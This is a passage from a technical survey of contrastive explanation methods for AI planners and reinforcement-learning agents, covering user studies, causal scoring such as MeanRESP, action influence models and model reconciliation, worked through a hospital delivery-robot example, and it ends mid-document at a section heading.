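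The 160 answers were between 7 and 88 words long. Two coders classed each answer as causal if it gave a reason for the difference, or descriptive if it only said what the difference was. In one question, the satellite had to use a certain instrument for one picture, and the new plan took longer because it needed a second instrument. The answer "Because more steps are involved as two instruments are being used" is descriptive. A causal answer pointed out that the goal also called for visible light, which the required instrument can't capture. The coders agreed on 89% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion.

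For each answer, the coders also identified the features of the problem that the person cited. Krarup and colleagues relaxed each feature in a formal model of the task and calculated that feature's convergence and perturbation.

| Result | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal answers | 123 of 160 | 77% |
| Descriptive answers | 37 of 160 | 23% |
| Answers that contained an abstraction | 151 of 160 | 94% |
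| Abstractions that closed the whole gap | 159 of 265 | 60% |
| Of those, abstractions that left the original plan's cost unchanged | 127 of 159 | 79.9% |
| Answers with exactly one abstraction, of those with any | 71 of 151 | 47% |

Of the other 106 abstractions, 58 closed part of the gap and 48 closed none of it.

Krarup and colleagues expected people to cite a single cause, but the results don't support this. Answers most often contained one abstraction, but 43 contained two, 30 contained three and 7 contained more. This study therefore gives designers of explanation programs no reason to insist on a single cause.

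Twenty people are a small sample, and each gave eight answers. The statistical tests treat all 160 answers and all 265 abstractions as independent, although one talkative or careful person could have contributed many of the abstractions. If we count each person as a single observation, as a rough worst case, 15 causal explainers out of 20 would still be unlikely if people were equally inclined either way, but 12 out of 20, which matches the 60%, could easily be chance. Krarup and colleagues call the study exploratory and leave proper tests of their hypotheses to later work.

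Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper's list of abstractions marks 144, not 127, as closing the gap without changing the original plan's cost. Of these, 37 concern how long an action, such as driving, takes. They seem mislabelled, because making an action faster would normally lower the original plan's cost too. Without them, 107 of the 159 remain, which is still about two thirds.

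The coders counted nearly any feature that could be relaxed, which makes the 94% less impressive. For example, one person wrote that the rover "must navigate a total of 3 times" instead of twice. Krarup and colleagues class this answer as descriptive, but they also extracted an abstraction from it, the time that driving takes. The study therefore shows that people cite features of the problem, but not that they imagine the problem without those features and replan in their heads. When the coders traced each phrase to its likely source, they attributed only 0.4% of the text to the plans for relaxed problems.

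But the participants did more than compare the two plans. Over 80% of the text came from other sources, such as the task description and their own reasoning. They also explained the three foils that had no second plan.

People's explanations were often wrong. In the satellite question about the slower plan, 27 of the 42 abstractions had no effect on the gap. In most of these, people blamed the time needed to switch on, calibrate or switch off an instrument, but the satellite can do these things while it does something else. A program that imitated people closely would make the same mistake, so Krarup and colleagues are right to recommend abstractions that close the gap completely rather than the ones people mention most.

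### Making the search faster

In a companion paper, Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026), use the study to improve the search. They add four rules for skipping sets of changes:

- The order of changes doesn't matter, so the program tries each combination only once. With 21 changes available, this reduces the sets of three from 7,980 to 1,330.
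- The program adds further changes to a set only while the relaxed foil plan still costs more than the original plan. After that, another change could only move the original plan's cost further from where it started.
- If a set of changes closes the gap, the program ignores every larger set that contains it. This matters because 489 of the 585 sets in the first delivery test closed the gap, presumably because most of them contained a smaller set that was already enough.
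- The program accepts a change only if the best plan for the relaxed original problem is part of the old plan, with no new actions.

The rule about larger sets also makes the answer easier to read, but the study gives it little support. The companion paper reports that people "tend to use fewer abstractions", although more than half of the answers with any abstraction had at least two.

The stopping rule can miss an answer. Suppose two changes close the gap only when made together, and each alone gives both plans a lower cost than the original but leaves them unequal. The program stops after each one and never tries the pair. This is harmless if the user wants only answers with a perturbation of 0, but it may leave a user with no answer where an imperfect one exists. An implementation should also follow the paper's argument rather than its pseudocode, which continues from sets that have already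 closed the gap and stops at those that haven't.

The paper also tests three heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding which change to try next. The first picks the change that leaves the smallest gap between the two relaxed plans. The second picks the change that alters the cost of the original plan least. The third picks the change that leaves the fewest actions appearing in the original plan or its relaxed version but not in both. Krarup and colleagues compared these with plain breadth-first search on 42 constrained problems from planning competitions, using two planners.

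| Search | Time to first set that closes the gap | Time to first set that also has no perturbation | Average number found of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 323 seconds | 429 seconds | 6 and 6 |
| Smallest remaining gap | 232 seconds | 339 seconds | 8 and 8 |
| Least change in cost | 252 seconds | 356 seconds | 8 and 7 |
| Fewest changed actions | 218 seconds | 327 seconds | 6 and 6 |

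Counting changed actions cut the time to find a first answer by about a third and the time to find an ideal one by about a quarter. Looking for the smallest remaining gap was nearly as fast and found more answers. All four searches used the new rules, so these savings come only from the heuristics. Krarup and colleagues didn't measure how much time the rules save.

The gains are modest because the method still relies mostly on the planner. Krarup and colleagues also chose the constraints at random, and many made the problem impossible to solve without several changes. Questions from real users might be easier to answer. The paper calls its explanations "human-aligned" because they share features with those in the study, but no users have rated them yet.

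### When several changes close the gap

Removing the spoilage event, the freshness requirement or the need for refrigeration makes the two trucks equal in every case. These are links in one causal chain, since the meat spoils because the truck isn't refrigerated, and the driver can't deliver it because it has spoiled. The measures give all three the same score, so choosing which one to mention requires another criterion. The explanation needs to mention refrigeration if the manager could buy a refrigerator, or the 22 minutes if the manager could sell the meat frozen.

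The program can choose a bizarre answer. Its best answers for the delivery problem included eight single changes, and the first it found removed the fact that food is in a particular truck. In the relaxed problem, the refrigerated truck stays at the depot and keeps the meat cold from a distance while the ordinary truck delivers it. The gap closes, and the original plan's cost doesn't change. The later rule against new actions probably wouldn't exclude this answer, because it applies only to the refrigerated truck's own plan.

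Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, deal with such cases by requiring changes to be plausible. They look for the smallest changes to a planning problem that would allow, or force, plans with a property the user wants. In one example, based on the same delivery problem, the driver starts at a coffee shop and the truck at the depot, and no plan exists unless the driver starts at the depot too. The user can add a logical formula to rule out impossible changes, such as putting one truck in two places at once. A similar formula could require the meat to be inside the truck that cools it. But someone has to write these rules, and may not think of the remote refrigerator until the program generates it.

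Gigante and colleagues also distinguish their question, how to change the problem so that something becomes possible, from "why A rather than B?", which looks back at a particular choice. An answer to their question may make the foil possible without making it as good as the original plan. For the heavy truck without refrigeration, lifting the weight limit would answer their question but explain only part of the gap.

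Two obstacles can also block the same route. Suppose the meat spoils after 22 minutes and the bridge on the way to the cereal customer is too weak.

| What the program removes | Refrigerated truck | Ordinary truck | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoilage | 25 | 35 | 0 |
| The weight limit | 25 | 35 | 0 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 1 |

Each obstacle is enough to cause the delay, so removing only one doesn't prevent it, and both would count as irrelevant if judged separately. The breadth-first search handles this correctly because it goes on to try pairs and reports the two obstacles together. But the user study scored each abstraction separately, so it may have marked people down for citing causes whose effect shows only when they are removed together.

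Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, study plans that can't achieve every goal. In their example, a parent can't both cook dinner and take the children to a match, so giving up either one solves the problem. With more goals, the number of smallest sufficient sets, and so of possible answers, can grow exponentially. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest mentioning several explanations if several causes would each have been enough. For example, a user who hears only about spoilage when the bridge is also too weak might pack ice, send the ordinary truck and still lose ten minutes. In other cases, they suggest choosing the few explanations that suit the conversation.

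### The price of a search

The program must solve two planning problems for every set of changes. When actions have fixed results and the model has no numbers, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Gigante and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is usually no harder than this, but that doesn't make either task quick. When the model includes numbers such as fuel levels, no method can decide in every case whether a plan exists, and the programs by Krarup and colleagues handle such models.

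The planner runs for a limited time and returns the best plan it has found, so the program may be comparing plans that are not optimal. If the planner does unusually badly on one of the two relaxed problems, the costs can still differ after the program has removed a real cause. If it does badly on both, the costs can match by accident. The original comparison can also be flawed. When the foil plan is worse only because the planner missed a better one, no feature of the problem explains the gap, but the program may still find one whose removal happens to close it. An engineer can guard against this by giving the planner more time on the relaxed problems that the final answer depends on.

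### A model that someone has to write

The program can only relax what the model contains. In the classical version of the hospital task, it could remove the ward's penalty of 6 but not the trolleys, because that model doesn't include them. An agent that learned by trial and error may have no explicit model. An engineer could remove the trolleys from its simulator, but the agent would keep avoiding the ward until it was retrained, so a test before retraining would suggest that the trolleys didn't matter.

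Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* that writing a planning model takes time and expertise. They use language models to draft planning models from plain descriptions, and other programs to check the drafts. They look for errors such as two names for the same fact, like "tile-clear" and "tile-free". A planner might still find good plans despite such an error, but a search for causes could fail. If a drafted delivery model required the meat to be both "fresh" and "unspoiled", removing one condition would leave the other in force, and the gap would stay at ten minutes.

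Researchers usually test drafted models by checking the resulting plans. *PDDLCoder* (2026), for example, judges a model by whether its plans run and reach the goal, and does not claim that the model is equivalent to a correct handwritten one. This test is reasonable for planning but not for explanation. A drafted model might leave out spoilage and instead ban the ordinary truck from the road to the cereal customer. Both trucks would still get the right plans, with the right times of 25 and 35 minutes. But the program would explain the difference by the road ban, and a user who believed it would have no reason to pack ice.

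## Using a causal model of the planner's calculation

Relaxing a planning problem can show that the hospital robot would use the ward if there were no trolleys, but not how rare the trolleys would have to become before it did. If the robot plans with an MDP, an engineer can find out by changing one number at a time in its calculation and checking whether it still takes the corridor. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) makes this a general method by treating the calculation as a causal model.

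### From equations to causes

A structural causal model consists of variables and functions that compute some of them from others, and a planner that solves an MDP already has both. Nashed and colleagues draw an arrow from each reward, transition probability and state value to whatever the planner computes from it, with the last arrows pointing to the action.

This approach uses two causal models, because either the situation or the planning problem could have been different. In the first model, the variables are features of the state, such as the time of day, and the policy stays the same. If the robot takes the corridor at noon but would go through the ward at midnight, the time of day is a cause, which gives an answer like "because it is noon". In the second model, the situation stays the same, but the engineer changes a reward or a transition probability and solves the MDP again, which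 may produce a different policy. This model leads to answers like "because one trip in five ends in a collision".

Anyone who builds the second model should correct one of the paper's equations. As printed, the rule for choosing an action adds up the values of the possible next states but leaves out the reward for the step itself. Both of the robot's routes end at the nurses' station, where it has nothing left to earn, so both would score 0 under the printed rule.

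### Testing a variable and scoring it

The test comes from Halpern and Pearl's work on actual causes, which Miller also used to define contrastive causes. Let X be a variable with the actual value x. In slightly simplified form, X = x is a weak cause of the agent's choice if it meets two conditions:

1. X really has the value x, and the agent really makes the choice.
2. There is another value x′ for X, and a set W of changes to other variables, such that:
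   - with X = x′ and all the changes in W, the agent chooses differently;
   - with X = x, the agent still makes the same choice, whether the engineer applies all, some or none of the changes in W.

A weak cause is an actual cause if no smaller part of it is also a weak cause. Often changing X alone is enough, and W is empty. W is needed when either of two causes would be enough to produce the choice by itself. Suppose trolleys stand both at the ward door and by the lift, each place with an expected penalty of 6. The ward is then worth 20 − 4 − 12 = 4. Clearing either place alone raises this only to 10, still below the corridor's 12. But once the lift is clear, clearing the door raises the ward to 16 and changes the choice. The trolleys at the door are therefore a cause, with clearing the lift as W.

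The responsibility of a cause is 1/(1 + |W|), where |W| is the number of other variables that have to change. A cause scores 1 if changing it alone would change the action, and the trolleys at the door score 1/2. Nashed and colleagues' main algorithm, MeanRESP, refines this by trying every possible value of X. If no other variable has to change, the score is the share of X's possible values that would change the action. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the same effect in classifiers, where two causes that can each change the result alone may have different scores because changing one may alter the result less often than changing the other.

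The number of sets to check doubles with each added variable, so MeanRESP samples them for larger problems. Nashed and colleagues prove that sampling never reports a false cause, although it can miss a real one. The chance of missing a cause with a score of 0.13 after 20 samples is at most about 6%.

### A robot with four goals

Nashed and colleagues try the method on a simulated robot that moves across a grid toward one of four goals. It knows its location, how long it has before it breaks down, and whether its square is normal, dangerous or suitable for repairs.

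In one scenario, the robot is two steps from breaking down and goes left. Among the state features, time to failure has the highest score (0.85), followed by location (0.68) and type of square (0.60). If the robot had headed straight for a nearby goal worth 90, it would have broken down on the way.

Another scenario shows where such a score comes from. Going left leads to one of two goals, each worth 80. Going right almost always leads to a goal worth 70, but has a 0.01 chance of leading to one worth 100. If we call that chance T and ignore the small penalty for each step, going right is worth 70 + 30T, which is more than 80 when T is above 1/3. Two thirds of the possible values of T would therefore change the robot's choice, and the reported score is 0.66. The chances of reaching each goal on the left don't matter, because both are worth the same.

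Two further scenarios differ only in the reward for a repair. When that reward is −1, the causes of going left are the rewards at the first goal (0.30) and the third (0.55). When it is 2, the robot plans to repair itself over and over, and only the third goal's reward (0.55) remains a cause. Nashed and colleagues present this as a way to notice a badly specified objective.

But their list of causes omits the repair reward, which is the number the designer got wrong. Changing it alone has no effect, since the robot goes left in both scenarios. It is still a cause by their own definition if W is a sufficiently low reward at the first goal. With that low reward, the robot that earns 2 for each repair still goes left, because its plan never reaches the first goal, while the robot that loses 1 for each repair changes direction. A program that tries only single changes would not find this cause.

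### Where the hospital robot changes its mind

Let p be the chance of a collision in the ward, and m the penalty for each minute. The corridor is worth 20 − 8m, and the ward is worth 20 − 4m − 30p. The robot takes the corridor as long as 4m is less than 30p. At present, 4m is 4 and 30p is 6.

| Variable | Now | The robot switches to the ward if it is | Both routes at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
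| Chance of a collision | 0.2 | below 4/30, about 0.133 | 12 |
| Cost of a minute | 1 | above 6/4 = 1.5 | 8 |
| Penalty for a collision | 30 | below 4/0.2 = 20 | 12 |
| Reward for a delivery | 20 | never | no threshold |

Each threshold holds only if the other numbers stay the same. If the penalty for a minute were 1.2, for example, the chance of a collision would only have to fall below 0.16.

The chance of a collision and the cost of a minute are both causes of the detour, and their scores don't settle which one to mention. The scores depend on the range of values that the engineer allows:

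| Range of values | Score for the chance of a collision | Score for the cost of a minute |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to twice the present value | 0.133/0.4 = 0.33 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 |
| Chance from 0 to 1, cost from 0 to 10 | 0.13 | 8.5/10 = 0.85 |

The collision chance has the higher score in the first row, and the cost of a minute has the higher score in the second, although the robot and the hospital are the same in both. For their own robot, Nashed and colleagues let every reward range from −100 to 100. An engineer who reports a score should also report the range, or give the threshold instead.

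The foil is a better guide to which cause the engineer should mention. If the nurse asks why the robot took the corridor rather than the ward, the engineer should mention the trolleys, because they are a difference between the two routes, while the penalty per minute is the same on both. But if the nurse asks why this robot took the corridor while another one went through the ward, and the other robot's penalty per minute is 2, the engineer should mention the difference in penalty, because the trolleys are the same for both robots.

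The answer also depends on what the nurse already knows. A nurse who has never seen a trolley at the ward door needs to hear about the trolleys, but one who walks past them every morning needs a number, either the robot's estimate of the risk or how many minutes it treats as equal to one collision. If told "The robot would go through the ward if the penalty for each minute were 50% higher", the second nurse could dispute that penalty with the designer.

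MeanRESP doesn't use the foil in this way. Nashed and colleagues write the question as two statements, that the agent takes A and that it doesn't take B, but acknowledge that the second is redundant when the agent takes exactly one action in each state. The program therefore counts any change that stops the agent from taking A, whatever it does instead. Suppose the robot can also stay at the pharmacy and earn 0. If a delivery earned less than 8, both routes would be worth less than 0 and the robot would stay. So the delivery reward would count as a cause of the detour, even if a nurse asked only why the robot didn't go through the ward. To answer that nurse, the engineer should count only the changes that send the robot through the ward.

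### Which explanations people preferred

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports a study with 189 people. Participants watched three clips of a simulated car on a motorway and, after each one, ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four explanations came from the causal method, one each based on state features, rewards, transition probabilities and future states. The other three came from older methods that rely on rules of thumb, one for each of the first three kinds of information.

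For each kind of information that both methods used, people preferred the causal explanation. In one example, the older method's only explanation for a lane change to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal method added that the car was two seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty.

The kind of information also mattered, since the older explanations based on state features ranked above the causal ones based on rewards or transition probabilities. For a designer who wants to please users, choosing familiar facts may therefore help as much as using a formal definition of cause. The study recorded only preferences, so it doesn't show that anyone understood the car better.

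In a second study, Nashed and colleagues split some 200 people into two groups of about equal size. They told one group that they were passengers and the other that they could take over the driving. The groups differed significantly only in how they rated explanations based on future states.

### Chains from actions to rewards

An engineer can't solve the MDP again if the agent learned by trial and error and has no model. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) proposed action influence models for such agents. An action influence model is a graph of quantities in the task, with arrows showing which quantities affect which. Each arrow is labeled with an action, because the effect occurs only when the agent takes that action. A person draws the graph, and during training a program estimates the size of each effect from the agent's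 recorded experience.

Their main example is an agent that plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and armies. The agent builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build a barracks. The program follows the arrows from each action to the rewards:

- Supply depot: more depots → a larger army → more enemy units and buildings destroyed
- Barracks: more barracks → a larger army → more enemy units and buildings destroyed

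To shorten the answer, the method keeps only the first quantity in each chain, the last one before the reward, and the reward itself. It then estimates the conditions in which building a barracks would have been the best choice and compares them with the real ones. The agent has one supply depot but would have three in the imagined case, and every other number listed is the same.

This suggests that a good answer would be that the agent chose a depot because it had only one, and that with three it would have built a barracks. But the program's sentence leaves out both numbers. The reason it gives is that a depot is "more desirable" because the agent wants more depots in order to destroy more units and buildings. A barracks serves the same goal, so this doesn't explain why the agent chose the depot.

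Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. After a training phase, participants watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who always chose "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

| What participants received in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clips only | 8.53 |
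| Which quantities an action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chains, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Causal chains | 10.90 |

The group with the simpler causal chains did significantly better than the first two groups, but the group with the detailed chains did not. None of the explanations significantly affected trust. Participants could ask both "why" and "why not" questions, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of comparing two actions.

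### From drawn graphs to learned ones

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) continued this line of work. It analysed 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about such agents, and found that they mostly mentioned a later action that the present one made possible. For example, an agent builds a barracks so that it can train soldiers. The paper added these later actions to the causal chains, and the new explanations did better than two alternatives in a study with 90 people.

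Later researchers tried to avoid drawing the graph by hand, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* names as the method's main shortcoming. In 2023, Yu and colleagues used statistical tests to find the graph's arrows and extended the approach to continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel. The method in *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses no graph. It samples many ways events could have gone, using a model that predicts future states, and ranks the causes of a decision from these samples.

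Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) object in *CausalXRL* that the statistical tests become very slow as graphs grow. Their own program estimates how each quantity affects changes in every other, holding the rest constant, and draws an arrow if the estimated effect is clearly different from zero. Computation time grows only with the square of the number of quantities, though experts still choose the quantities.

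Zhang and colleagues also stop attaching arrows to actions. Their graphs show how quantities such as the numbers of workers and soldiers affect one another. They argue that in a strategy game with many units, an arrow from attacking units to damage on the enemy base only shows people what they could see by watching. Such graphs suit questions about an agent's strategy, but someone who asks why it did A rather than B still has to connect each action to those quantities.

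### What each method needs, and what a wrong graph does

| Method | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Nashed and colleagues, changing the situation | The agent's policy and a list of state features |
| Nashed and colleagues, changing the model | All the rewards and transition probabilities, and a planner that can run again |
| Madumal and colleagues | A causal graph and records of the agent's experience |
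| Gyevnar and colleagues | A model that predicts future states |
| Zhang and colleagues | A list of meaningful quantities and records of the agent's experience |

An arrow missing from the causal graph can make a sensible choice look foolish. If someone draws the hospital graph by hand and leaves out the arrow from driving through the ward to collisions, the two routes in the graph differ only in time, 8 minutes against 4. The nurse would then hear that the robot picked the slower route for no benefit.

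An arrow from the wrong quantity is harder to notice. Suppose visitors and trolleys both arrive in the ward at mealtimes, but the graph includes only the number of visitors. That number will predict collisions well, and the engineer will tell the nurse that the robot avoids the ward because of the visitors. If the hospital bans visitors at mealtimes, the trolleys will still be there and the robot will still take the corridor. Zhang and colleagues rule out this error by assuming that their list includes every quantity that matters, which ordinary records can't confirm.

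A causal graph can predict accurately and still contain the wrong cause. Madumal and colleagues' models predicted up to 94.7% of the StarCraft agent's actions, but a graph with visitors in place of trolleys would also predict well as long as the two arrived at the same times. To tell which is the cause, someone has to change one without the other, for example by keeping visitors out for a week while the kitchen carries on as usual. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) follows Judea Pearl in separating what an agent can learn by seeing, by doing and by imagining. It places "Why did I do this instead of that?" in the last group, so records of what happened aren't enough to answer it.

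Nashed and colleagues avoid this problem for short tasks because their graph comes from the planner's own equations. In tasks without a fixed end, the values of states can depend on one another in a loop. The method then has to cut some of the graph's arrows, which makes its answers approximate.

An exact graph of the planner's calculation includes any false assumption the planner makes about the hospital, such as a collision chance of 0.2 after the trolleys have gone. The method will still find that this number caused the detour. An action influence model trained only on trips made since the trolleys went would contain no collisions, so it couldn't explain why the robot still avoids the ward.

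## Checking that an answer is true, fits the questioner and helps

The engineer tells the nurse that the robot took the corridor because of trolleys at the ward door. That answer could fail because the trolleys had nothing to do with the robot's choice, or because the nurse already knew about them. It could also be true and new to the nurse but still not help anyone understand or supervise the robot.

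### Change the cause and plan again

An engineer who cites a cause predicts that, without it, the robot's preference for the corridor would shrink or reverse. To test this, the engineer changes the cause in the planner's model, leaves everything else alone, runs the planner again and compares the two routes.

| Change to the robot's model | Corridor | Ward | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | +2 |
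| No trolleys at the ward door | 12 | 16 | −4 |
| A collision chance of 0.15 instead of 0.2 | 12 | 11.5 | +0.5 |
| A delivery earns 10 instead of 20 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| The corridor takes 4 minutes instead of 8 | 16 | 10 | +6 |

Removing the trolleys reverses the robot's preference, so they explain its choice. Lowering the risk a little only shrinks the gap, which shows that the trolleys contribute to the preference for the corridor but not that they decided it. If the robot still prefers the corridor after the engineer has completely removed a cause, the answer is incomplete. This happens when trolleys stand both at the ward door and by the lift, so the engineer has to mention both places.

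Halving the reward for a delivery leaves the gap at 2, so "because deliveries matter" doesn't answer the nurse's question. Shortening the corridor widens the gap, because the corridor's length was a reason not to take it.

The planner has to work out a new policy each time the model changes. Suppose the engineer's answer is that the robot has no way to wait at the ward door. Adding a waiting action to the model changes nothing if the robot keeps its old policy, which never waits. If the planner runs again, it uses the new action, and the ward's value rises from 10 to 15. An agent that learned by trial and error has to retrain before it can use the new action.

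Running the planner again with nothing changed is also useful, because a planner that samples at random or stops at a time limit may return a different result. When Liu and colleagues repeated their runs of a language-model agent, the best action changed at nearly half of the decision points they could compare. If the reward difference changes by 3 between identical runs, a drop of 2 after removing the trolleys is no evidence that the trolleys mattered.

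Replanning can also expose an answer that cites a real fact about the hospital that played no part in the decision. Suppose trolleys do stand at the ward door, but the robot's map omits them and wrongly marks the door as locked. Hospital staff will find "because of the trolleys" convincing, but the engineer will find no trolleys in the model to remove, and the robot would take the corridor even if the real ones were gone.

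### True of the robot's model, false of the hospital

Replanning takes place inside the robot's model, so it can't show whether the model is right. If the hospital has moved the trolleys and nobody has updated the robot, removing them from its model still reverses its preference. The answer passes the test and correctly explains why the robot took the corridor, but a porter who goes to clear the ward door will find no trolleys there.

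The engineer can avoid misleading the porter by saying that the robot expected trolleys, not that there are trolleys. Somebody then has to compare the model with the hospital, because the robot no longer goes through the ward and won't discover the mistake itself. If the chance of a collision were still 0.2, the robot would complete 14 trips through the ward without one only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Two weeks of daily trips without a collision would be good evidence that the 0.2 is out of date.

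An agent's model can also be wrong about the person it works for. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) imagine a teacher who asks a language-model agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps, confirms that the price matches the website and tells the agent to buy the tickets. On arrival, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. Only the teacher could have corrected that assumption, but the teacher didn't know that residency affected the price.

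### What the questioner doesn't know

Someone who asks "why A rather than B?" often thinks that B would have been better. If the planner is right, that person's model of the task must differ from the planner's. In 2017 Chakraborti and colleagues proposed using explanations to remove such differences, an approach called model reconciliation. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) describes the aim as updating the person's model so that they can evaluate the plan correctly.

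Suppose the nurse has never seen a trolley at the ward door. In the nurse's model the ward is worth 16 and the corridor 12, so it makes sense to ask why the agent chose the corridor. Once the engineer adds the risk of a collision, the ward's value falls to 10, below the corridor's. The nurse was right about everything else, so the engineer only needs to mention that risk.

Sreedharan and colleagues use the foil as evidence of what the person already knows. In their example, a Mars rover that has to collect a rock sample drives to its lander, recharges there and then drives to the rock. One observer asks why it didn't go straight to the rock, and evidently doesn't know that the rover needs its battery above 75% to take a sample. An engineer asks why it didn't go straight to the rock, charge from its solar cells and then take the sample. The engineer's plan already allows for the battery, so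 the missing fact is that the solar panels aren't switched on.

Their program chooses what to say in four steps:

1. The designer lists facts that users may not know about. For the rover, these are three battery thresholds, whether its sample store is full, and whether its solar panels are on.
2. The program deletes different combinations of these facts from the rover's model. Each simplified model is a guess at how the user pictures the task.
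3. It discards every model in which the user's plan would fail, since the user evidently thinks the plan would work.
4. It looks for the cheapest set of facts to restore so that the user's plan fails in all the remaining models. The cost is the number of changes that the user has to make to their own model.

For the first observer, the 75% threshold is enough, and the program leaves out the solar panels and the sample store. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that the program doesn't have to identify which of the remaining models is the user's, because the least demanding explanation for the most simplified of these models is also the least demanding for the user.

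The search is harder when a user suggests several plans at once, because each plan may need a different fact to rule it out. The program can then repeatedly pick the fact that rules out the most remaining plans relative to the fact's cost. On a set of satellite problems with four suggested plans each, this shortcut took about a third as long as an exhaustive search, and the cost of its explanations was only 1.4% higher.

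A nurse who asks only "rather than the ward" reveals much less than the rover's users, who write out whole plans. A second nurse might know all about the trolleys but think that a collision is only as bad as ten minutes' delay. The ward would then count as 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 minutes and the corridor as 8, so telling this nurse about the trolleys again won't help. Both nurses ask the question in the same words, so the engineer has to find out what each of them knows.

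Model reconciliation also corrects only the person, not the planner. The 2021 method can show why a user's plan fails even if the user has false beliefs about the task, but not if the user is thinking of something that the robot's model lacks. A third nurse may know that porters will move a trolley if asked, which the robot's model doesn't cover. A fourth may know that the trolleys have gone. If the engineer persuades the fourth nurse to accept the robot's model, the nurse will replace a true belief with a false one. The engineer therefore has good reason to compare the model with the hospital before correcting anybody.

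Sreedharan and colleagues tested two levels of detail on 28 students, who played a puzzle game in which they had to turn on a switch and then push a box to a target. Nobody told them what each action did or required. Whenever they tried something impossible, half saw the full model of the game, and the other half saw a simplified one built around a condition they had just failed to meet.

The students with simplified models finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 seconds for the others, and rated their workload at 8.4 out of 20 rather than 10.1. The groups were small, and the paper reports no statistical test of either difference. No group received a simplified model aimed at the wrong gap in their knowledge, so the study supports simplifying the model but doesn't show how much the students gained from explanations that matched their own mistakes.

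### People who can't follow the reasoning

A person can have all the facts and still be unable to work out what follows from them. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) addresses this problem. Its example is a robot chef that says it can't bake a cake. The obstacle is that the kitchen has no whisk, but the robot's full model also covers how its arms can move and how often things slip from its grip, and few people could work through all that.

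Their program simplifies the model in four ways. It removes facts, such as the limits on the robot's movements. It ignores probabilities and lets each action have whichever possible result best suits the plan. It replaces the goal with an earlier one, in this case making the batter. It leaves out actions that the robot could never take, such as using an industrial mixer in a home kitchen. The user then sees an attempt to make batter that fails at the mixing step.

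Such a model is false in many details, but the program's simplifications, like Krarup and colleagues' abstractions, never make the task harder. If the robot can't make a cake when nothing slips and its arms can reach anywhere, it can't make one in the real kitchen either. Sreedharan and colleagues call this property soundness. Any limit on cost or the chance of success that holds in the simplified model must also hold in the full one. The researchers also want the robot to tell the user that the model is a simplification.

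The program keeps a simplification only if the conclusion still holds. In the hospital, the ward has an expected cost of 10 and the corridor a cost of 8. If the program ignored probabilities, the planner could assume that the ward door was always clear, which would cut the ward's cost to 4 and make it the better route. The program would therefore have to keep the risk of a collision in its answer to the nurse.

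Soundness ensures that the explanation is correct in concluding that B is no better than A, but not that it cites the right cause. A model that gave the ward a cost of 10 and left out the trolleys would also be sound. An engineer who wants to tell the porter what to clear still has to test the cited cause by changing it and planning again.

To test the simplifications, Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 180 people online and divided them into six groups of 30. Everyone read a dialogue in which a system plans a trip to catch a flight, and a traveller asks why the trip can't be done in an hour. They then chose from five ways to speed it up, two of which were correct. One group got an explanation that used all four simplifications, another got one that contained the full model, and each of the other four groups got one that left out one simplification.

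| | All four simplifications | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the explanation | 1,493 characters | 4,596 characters |
| People included in the analysis | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| People with a correct answer | 22 | 18 |
| Average time they took | 238 seconds | 394 seconds |
| People satisfied with the explanation | 85% | 90% |

The simplified explanation was clearly quicker to use, but much of the time saved may be reading time, because the longer one has about 500 extra words, which take most people around two minutes to read. Length doesn't explain all the differences in time, though. People whose explanation included irrelevant actions took longer (370 seconds for 2,274 characters) than people whose explanation kept all the facts (300 seconds for 3,211 characters).

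The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Sreedharan and colleagues point to the fall from 22 correct answers to 18, but as a share of the people they analysed, correct answers rose from 81% to 86%. They had excluded anyone who ran out of time or failed a question about the instructions, and a long explanation makes exclusion more likely. Counting all 30 people in each group, 73% and 60% answered correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

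People were most satisfied with the full model, although it slowed them down. Similarly, many participants in a study by Amitai and colleagues ranked the combination of videos and reward bars last, even though it had helped them most. Asking people whether they like an answer is therefore a poor way to find out whether it helps.

### When a contrast is harder to use

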